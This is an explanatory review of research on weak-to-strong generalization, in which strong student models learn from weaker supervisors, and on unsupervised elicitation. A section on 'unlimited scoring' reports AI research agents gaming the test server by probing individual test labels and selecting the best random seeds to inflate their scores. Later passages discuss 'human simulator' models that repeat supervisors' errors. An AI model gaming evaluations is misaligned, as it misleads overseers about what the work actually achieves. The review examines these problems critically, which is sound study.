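1. **Ask the untrained student.** The method presents each pair of responses, A and B, in several prompts and in both orders. It averages how strongly the student prefers A to get a prior probability, *p*, that A is better.
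2. **Estimate when the supervisor errs.** A small statistical model predicts two rates for each comparison. One, *t*, is the chance that the supervisor picks A when A is better, and the other, *u*, is the chance that it picks A when B is better. These depend on the supervisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the two agree. The method chooses the settings that make the observed weak labels most probable.
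3. **Correct the label.** Bayes' rule combines the supervisor's answer with the student's prior. If the supervisor picked A, the corrected probability that A is better is tp / (tp + u(1 − p)).
4. **Train and repeat.** The student trains on the corrected labels, after an adjustment to how confident they are. Its new predictions then help to re-estimate the error rates and correct the labels again. The method does this twice.

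Suppose the supervisor picks A, but the student gives A only a 20% chance of being better. If *t* is 0.7 and *u* is 0.4, the corrected probability that A is better is about 30%, so the student overrules the supervisor. If the supervisor is more reliable, with *t* at 0.95 and *u* at 0.05, the corrected probability is about 83%, and the supervisor's choice stands. Unlike a confidence loss with a fixed weight, this method can treat two equally confident weak labels differently.

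The method has no true answers to check the supervisor against, so it depends heavily on the student's prior to tell when the supervisor is wrong. The overall chance that the supervisor picks A is *tp* + *u*(1 − *p*). If the student is undecided about every comparison, *p* is always 0.5 and this chance becomes (*t* + *u*)/2. A perfect supervisor (*t* = 1, *u* = 0) then fits the labels exactly as well as one that flips a coin (*t* = *u* = 0.5). The calculation can separate these cases only if the student already has some useful preferences.

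#### Unlimited scoring

The agents did not have the test labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods.

Some agents exploited this directly. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring one, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out individual test labels by changing one answer and seeing whether the PGR rose. Capping submissions prevented this only when the cap was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

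The 0.97 is therefore the best score on a test that guided the search, so it probably overstates how well the method would do on new comparisons. Choosing the highest score has this effect even when no one cheats. If luck gives PGR a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 equally good submissions will score about 0.13 above their average. Luck on that scale could explain much of the difference between 0.85 and 0.97, but not the whole rise from 0.23. Including unfamiliar datasets in the test does not solve this, because the agents could optimize for those too.

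In a follow-up on other alignment problems, Anthropic had agents optimize three to five benchmarks at once and held out further benchmarks to check the results.

#### Tests on other tasks and a larger model

Tasks the agents were not optimizing for provide a better test of their methods. The researchers applied two of the methods to judging math and code solutions, allowing new settings for each task but no changes to the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, about double the researchers' own result on code. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on math but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker for code.

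The researchers also tried the error-rate method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data about which responses are more helpful. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic says this tested the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, the method tested was the one that scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 has apparently not been tried at this scale.

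The cause seems to have been a poor prior. When the base model was asked to choose A or B, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit what the model knew, because they used only its immediate one-word choice without letting it reason first. If so, a larger student's knowledge helps only when the method can elicit it.

Apart from the Sonnet 4 trial, the experiment used a single student size. That trial does not isolate the effect of size, because the data and training system also changed. The researchers warn that methods found on small models may fail on large ones, and vice versa.

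### When the student's prior points elsewhere

A student can also have strong preferences about the wrong thing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on political statements. Each statement had one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the prompt specified which to judge. Most methods that relied on the model's own concepts tracked political leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy. Combining several predictors, or adding true labels from an easier task, helped only partly.

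These tests did not use weak labels, so they are only indirect evidence about weak-to-strong methods, but the error-rate method could go wrong in the same way. If the student consistently favored responses with a certain political leaning, its preferences would look strong and stable, and the method could treat the supervisor's correct answers as errors. In the earlier example, the student's 20% prior outweighed the supervisor's choice of A, and the calculation would be the same even if A were the better response.

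## Whether beating the supervisor shows that the intended concept was learned

A high PGR shows that a student gave more right answers than its supervisor on a particular test, but not how the student arrived at them. That matters if people will rely on the student for questions whose answers they cannot check.

### Three explanations for a high PGR

Burns and colleagues hoped for elicitation, in which the weak labels bring out a concept the student already had from pretraining. But a student can also beat its supervisor by averaging out errors it cannot predict, which it can do without already having the concept. Or it may have learned a substitute rule that matches the intended concept on the test set but not everywhere else. For example, a student meant to judge whether scientific claims are true might instead judge whether they sound like a textbook. The two rules would agree on most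 exam questions but disagree about a new discovery that contradicts the textbooks.

These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Larger students | New kinds of data | Systematic supervisor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Recover more if pretraining has made the concept more salient | Keep their lead wherever the concept applies | Correct many, unless the errors are easier to learn than the concept |
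| Averaging | Have no particular advantage | Do no better than the supervisor would without its random errors | Repeat them |
| Substitute rule | Could recover more or less | Lose their lead where the rule and the concept disagree | Correct only those the rule happens to get right |

More than one explanation can apply to the same student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* proposes that student and supervisor have complementary knowledge, and gives the example of how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after training on labels from a supervisor with 70%. If both models are right on 45 of 100 questions, at least one of them is right on 85. The student could then reach 75 by keeping most of what it knew and learning some of the rest from the labels, which would be partly elicitation and partly ordinary teaching.

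### How averaging can beat every teacher

In the chess experiment in *Transcendence*, the teachers were people, and the student had no earlier training that could have given it a concept of good play. The researchers trained three 50-million-parameter models on only the moves and results of Lichess games. One model saw games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to estimate its rating.

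The 1000 and 1300 models both reached about 1500, well above any player they had learned from, but the 1500 model did not surpass its teachers.

The improvement came from how the models chose their moves. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and 10% choose each of six worse moves. A model that reproduces these probabilities will play the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the model's temperature setting exaggerates the differences between the probabilities, so it plays the best move 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and almost 100% of the time near zero. The chess models beat their teachers only at low temperatures. The researchers also proved that a model that reproduces the experts' probabilities cannot beat the best expert, assuming unlimited data and experts who each label the same share of positions.

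Averaging players' moves doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make. If 60% of players fall for a tempting capture and 40% find the best move, a model trained on their games will play the capture every time at low temperature. In the experiments, models needed varied data to beat their teachers, and the paper links the 1500 model's failure to a lack of variety.

Something similar can happen in a weak-to-strong experiment, because a student that gives its most probable answer is in effect taking a vote among the labels of similar questions. This would explain why students removed random errors so well in the artificial SciQ experiment, but not why larger students recovered more on the language tasks, or why Yao, Wang and colleagues found almost no weak-to-strong generalization early in a student's pretraining. The student should have been able to take this vote at that stage too, unless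 it could not yet recognize which questions were similar.

### What a classifier can read inside the student

Burns and colleagues looked for the intended concept inside the student by training a linear classifier, often called a linear probe, on its frozen final-layer activations. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so if it does well, they must already contain the information for the task in a simple form.

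| Finetuning | What gives the answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Linear classifier trained on true answers | 72% |
| On weak labels | Linear classifier trained on true answers | 78% |
| On true answers | The finetuned model | 82% |

*Averages over a subset of the language datasets.*

Finetuning on weak labels closed 6 points of the 10-point gap between the first and last rows. Despite the labels' errors, it made the true answers easier to read from the model's activations, as would be expected if finetuning elicited a concept the student already had. If the student had replaced its own concept with its supervisor's, the true answers should have become harder to read.

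However, the classifier was also noticeably more accurate than the naively finetuned student. The student's activations contained information that its answers did not fully reflect.

For example, suppose a student's activations contain two features. T is +1 when an answer is true and −1 when it is false, and S is +1 when the supervisor would call the answer true and −1 otherwise. If the student answers according to the sign of 0.4T + 0.6S, it will follow the supervisor whenever T and S conflict, and so copy all the supervisor's errors. A classifier trained on the same activations with correct labels could put all its weight on T and get every question right.

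The true answers allow the classifier to choose T over S, and people supervising a superhuman model would not have those answers. The 78% therefore shows that the concept is available inside the model, but not that the model's answers depend on it. Even the evidence for availability is tentative, because the classifier was trained and tested on questions from the same datasets and could have found a substitute rule that works on them.

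Burns and colleagues noted a similar result by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), that models finetuned on biased labels can give very biased answers while still representing the desired concept well. Burns and colleagues suggested first using weak labels to make a concept easier to read, then looking for it with simpler methods. That would narrow the search, but it would still require a way to recognize the right concept without true answers.

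### Rules that ordinary tests cannot tell apart

Canavan and colleagues argue that standard datasets make it too easy to find the truth, because they often contain no feature more salient to the model than the truth. To test this, they took pairs of solutions to grade-school math problems, one right and one wrong. They made a randomly chosen solution in each pair stand out by adding extra punctuation, changing its tense, or saying that a character agreed with it.

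Since the change had nothing to do with correctness, a model that followed it would be right only half the time. But on the original problems, it might seem to have learned to recognize correct math. The tested methods did worse when the researchers added the most salient of these features. In another test, on comments from a news site, most methods tracked toxicity even when the prompt asked about a different quality.

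Weak labels could have helped these methods rule out a substitute rule, but only if the supervisor did not rely on that rule too. If a supervisor is right on 70% of the pairs and its errors are unrelated to the punctuation, a student that picks the correct solution will match 70% of the labels, while one that goes by the punctuation will match 50%, so training would favor picking the correct solution. But if the supervisor always picks the solution with extra punctuation, the student would learn to do the same.

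### Supervisors working with unfamiliar data

A supervisor's errors are likely to be worse when it labels data unlike its training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tests whether students can still beat their supervisors in this situation. The student is trained and tested on the new kind of data, so only the supervisor faces data unlike what it was trained on.

In the image experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The student was a newer network pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabeled pictures. The researchers froze the student and trained only a final layer on AlexNet's labels for either ordinary pictures or pictures with one of 19 kinds of corruption.

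| Pictures | Supervisor | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.3% | 64.0% | 74% |
| Changed brightness | 42.7% | 58.6% | 40% |
| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 53.0% | 10% |
| Fog | 13.9% | 47.3% | 2% |
| Impulse noise | 4.2% | 37.1% | −2% |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 30.9% | −9% |

*Selected results with the original AlexNet as supervisor.*

With this supervisor, PGR was negative for 6 of the 19 corruptions. When the researchers instead gave AlexNet a new final layer and retrained it on ordinary pictures, PGR was negative for 14. The study's main figure of 11 comes from averaging the two sets of results.

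The ceilings show that the student's frozen features still contained plenty of information about the corrupted pictures. With impulse noise, a final layer trained on true answers got 37% right in a task with 1,000 possible answers. Training on the weak labels brought out almost none of this ability. Elicitation therefore needs labels good enough to indicate what the student should report, even when its features already contain the information.

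The researchers also tested more realistic changes. In the medical task, the supervisor learned from Indian exam questions and labeled American ones.

| Task and change | Student | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals, new camera locations | DINO ViT-B/8 | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% | 4% |
| Tissue samples, new hospitals | DINO ViT-B/8 | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 2% |
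| Satellite images, new time period | DINO ViT-B/8 | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | −1% |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 30% |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | Qwen2.5-14B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 75.7% | 50% |
| Medical exams, new country | Meditron-7B | 25.7% | 26.0% | 27.6% | 18% |
| Medical exams, new country | Meditron-70B | 25.7% | 27.6% | 36.4% | 18% |

On the Amazon reviews, the Qwen2.5-7B student had a PGR of 53% when the supervisor labeled reviews by familiar reviewers, compared with 30% for new ones. A Llama student's PGR fell from 31% to 11%. These drops may understate the problem, because the students had more training examples in the tests with new reviewers. The preference results changed less. When supervisors trained on helpfulness judged harmlessness, students had a PGR of 22%, compared with 23% when supervisors were trained on harmlessness. Here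 too, the students whose supervisors were trained on helpfulness had more training examples.

These tests changed the data for the supervisor. When Le and colleagues instead tested students on unfamiliar preferences, the students still usually outperformed their supervisors, although both did worse.

#### Larger students with the same supervisor

In both size comparisons in the last table, the larger student was more accurate, and its PGR was higher or about the same. The study also tested a wider range of student sizes and averaged PGR over its classification tasks.

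| Supervisor | Smaller student | PGR | Larger student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11% | Qwen2.5-7B | 30% |
| GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B | 3% | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |
| ResNet18 | DINO ViT-S/8 | 20% | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 27% |
| SqueezeNet | DINO ViT-S/8 | 14% | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 14% |

The language results agree with the 2023 trend and are more consistent with elicitation than with averaging, but two model sizes per family are too few to establish a trend. In the image comparisons, the larger student was also pretrained with a newer method, so its size may not be why it did better.

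#### Combining several supervisors

The study's main proposal is to use several supervisors. The researchers trained three that differed only in their random starting values and, in some cases, small details of training. Averaging their labels raised mean PGR on the three realistic image tasks from 2% to 10%, so some of the errors caused by unfamiliar data differed between supervisors. Averaging did not help on the Amazon reviews.

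Their full method starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree. While training the student, it also learns how much weight to give each supervisor, and usually gives the most to the one most accurate on the new data. This raised mean PGR on the image tasks to 16%. On the Amazon reviews, it raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's PGR from 30% to 86%, but raised the 14-billion-parameter student's only from 50% to 54%.

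This is encouraging for human supervision, since several people can label the same data, though this would help less with mistakes that most people make. The experiments with misleading image backgrounds showed that students can inherit a supervisor's bias even when their own training data is balanced.

### Whether people are easier to imitate than small models

An advanced model might learn to answer with what it predicts a person would say, even when it has information that points to a different answer. Christiano and colleagues (2022), in theoretical work on getting models to report what they know, called such a model a human simulator. A human simulator and an honest model would give the same answer to any question that people can judge correctly, but they would differ on the questions people get wrong, where a superhuman model would be most useful.

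The 2023 experiments may make this problem look easier than it is, because models trained on human writing are probably better at predicting people than at predicting small models. Larger students might therefore copy more of a human supervisor's errors than smaller ones would. Recovery almost disappeared when the student could copy the supervisor's answer from the prompt.

Burns and colleagues argue that a model capable of writing complicated code should also have a good idea of whether the code does what the user asked, so flawed labels might be enough to bring out that concept. A more capable model may be better both at understanding the concept and at predicting people, so it is not obvious whether greater capability would favor learning the concept or imitating the supervisor.

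They also suggest three signs that the student has learned the right concept, which researchers could look for without true answers. The student should disagree with the labels where they are wrong, need little change to express the concept, and answer related questions consistently. Checking for these signs would rule out some bad students. But a model that predicts what a careful, consistent person would say could pass the last two tests, and without true answers it is hard to tell whether a disagreement with the labels is a correction or a mistake.

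The argument for elicitation also assumes that the model already has the right concept. Burns and colleagues' plan for using these methods depends on a superhuman model having a concept such as honesty that is natural to it and that people would endorse if they understood everything it did. They list this as an assumption researchers still need to check.

### Experiments with human labels

The most direct test would be to repeat the 2023 experiment with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggested having third graders supervise the strongest available models. No published experiment seems to have used human supervisors with student models of several sizes, but Wen, Ankner and colleagues compared human labels with labels that a pretrained model produced for itself in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025).

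Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that fit together. It starts with a few examples labeled at random, then adds or changes labels one at a time, looking for a high score:

score = α × predictability − contradictions

Predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others, calculated as a sum of log probabilities. An example of a contradiction would be labeling response A better than B and also B better than A. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

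One test used Alpaca, a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful and harmless of two responses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was right on 65.5% of the test comparisons when trained on crowdworkers' labels and 68.0% when trained on its own. The human labels evidently didn't bring out everything the model could do, although the difference is small.

The Alpaca test cannot show whether either model had become a human simulator. Its "true" answers are majority votes among four people, so a model scores best by predicting what most people would say, even when a shared bias makes them wrong.

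The researchers avoided this problem in a task with factual answers, where the model had to identify which of two blog posts was written by a man. They chose it because pretrained models are much better at it than people. Five annotators were right on about 60% of 100 test pairs, while the model reached about 80% whether it was trained on the true answers or on its own labels.

Prompting the model with human labels did not bring out its full ability, but this is weak evidence that it was imitating people. The annotators labeled only 48 training pairs and were right on 53.8% of them, or about 26. Labels that poor carry very little information about the task, so the model may have been unable to infer what they were meant to indicate.

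On a larger scale, the researchers trained two assistants based on Claude Sonnet 4. One learned from a reward model trained on high-quality human labels, and the other from a reward model trained on labels the pretrained model had produced. The two scored about the same on average, but the second did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. The scores came from another reward model, so they do not directly show which assistant people would prefer.

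These results are good evidence that pretrained models already represent concepts such as correctness and helpfulness. They are less informative about whether flawed human labels can elicit those concepts, because the most successful method uses no human labels. Wen and colleagues also tested whether the models were simply good at ignoring errors, by comparing the model's own labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. The labels with random errors worked substantially worse as examples in a prompt. Averaging out errors therefore cannot explain the result, at least when the model has only the examples that fit in a prompt.

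Their method fails when the intended concept is not salient. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. A model told only to pick the better poem had no way to know this and did no better than guessing. People need labels to convey a preference like that, and the student cannot use a different concept of its own to find mistakes in those labels.

### Whether pretraining gave the answers away

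The students in the 2023 study may also have done well because their pretraining data contained the answers, or something close to them. Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data included science questions similar to those in SciQ. A superhuman model, by contrast, might have knowledge that nobody has written down, perhaps learned by trial and error, which could be harder to elicit.

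To test this, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet to supervise two DINO models on ImageNet. The DINO models had learned from unlabeled pictures, so they had never seen the category names. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's frozen features using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 pictures, then tested it on another 10,000.

| Student | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
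|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly beat their supervisor, so weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model has never seen expressed as answers. The stronger student reached higher accuracy, gaining 7.6 points compared with 4.1, but its PGR was lower because its ceiling was so much higher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports higher PGRs in similar tests on ordinary ImageNet pictures (74% for the ResNet-50 and 61% for the ViT-B/8), but the stronger student's was again lower.

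Lao (2026), in *Position*, gives a reason to be careful with this reply: unlabeled pictures still contain a kind of human supervision, because photographers center objects in the frame and people choose which pictures go into a dataset. Lao argues that the training method also reflects human choices, such as treating a picture and its mirror image as the same thing. As evidence, Lao notes that adding training pictures improves DINO models' performance on ImageNet when the pictures focus on single objects, but worsens it when the added pictures are more general.

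Lao's argument is about how researchers describe unsupervised learning and does not involve weak-to-strong experiments. It doesn't invalidate the ImageNet result, since the students still had to learn the categories from AlexNet's labels. But human choices had probably made those categories unusually easy to find. The same may be true of the concepts that language models learn from human writing, though this is less likely for knowledge that people do not have.
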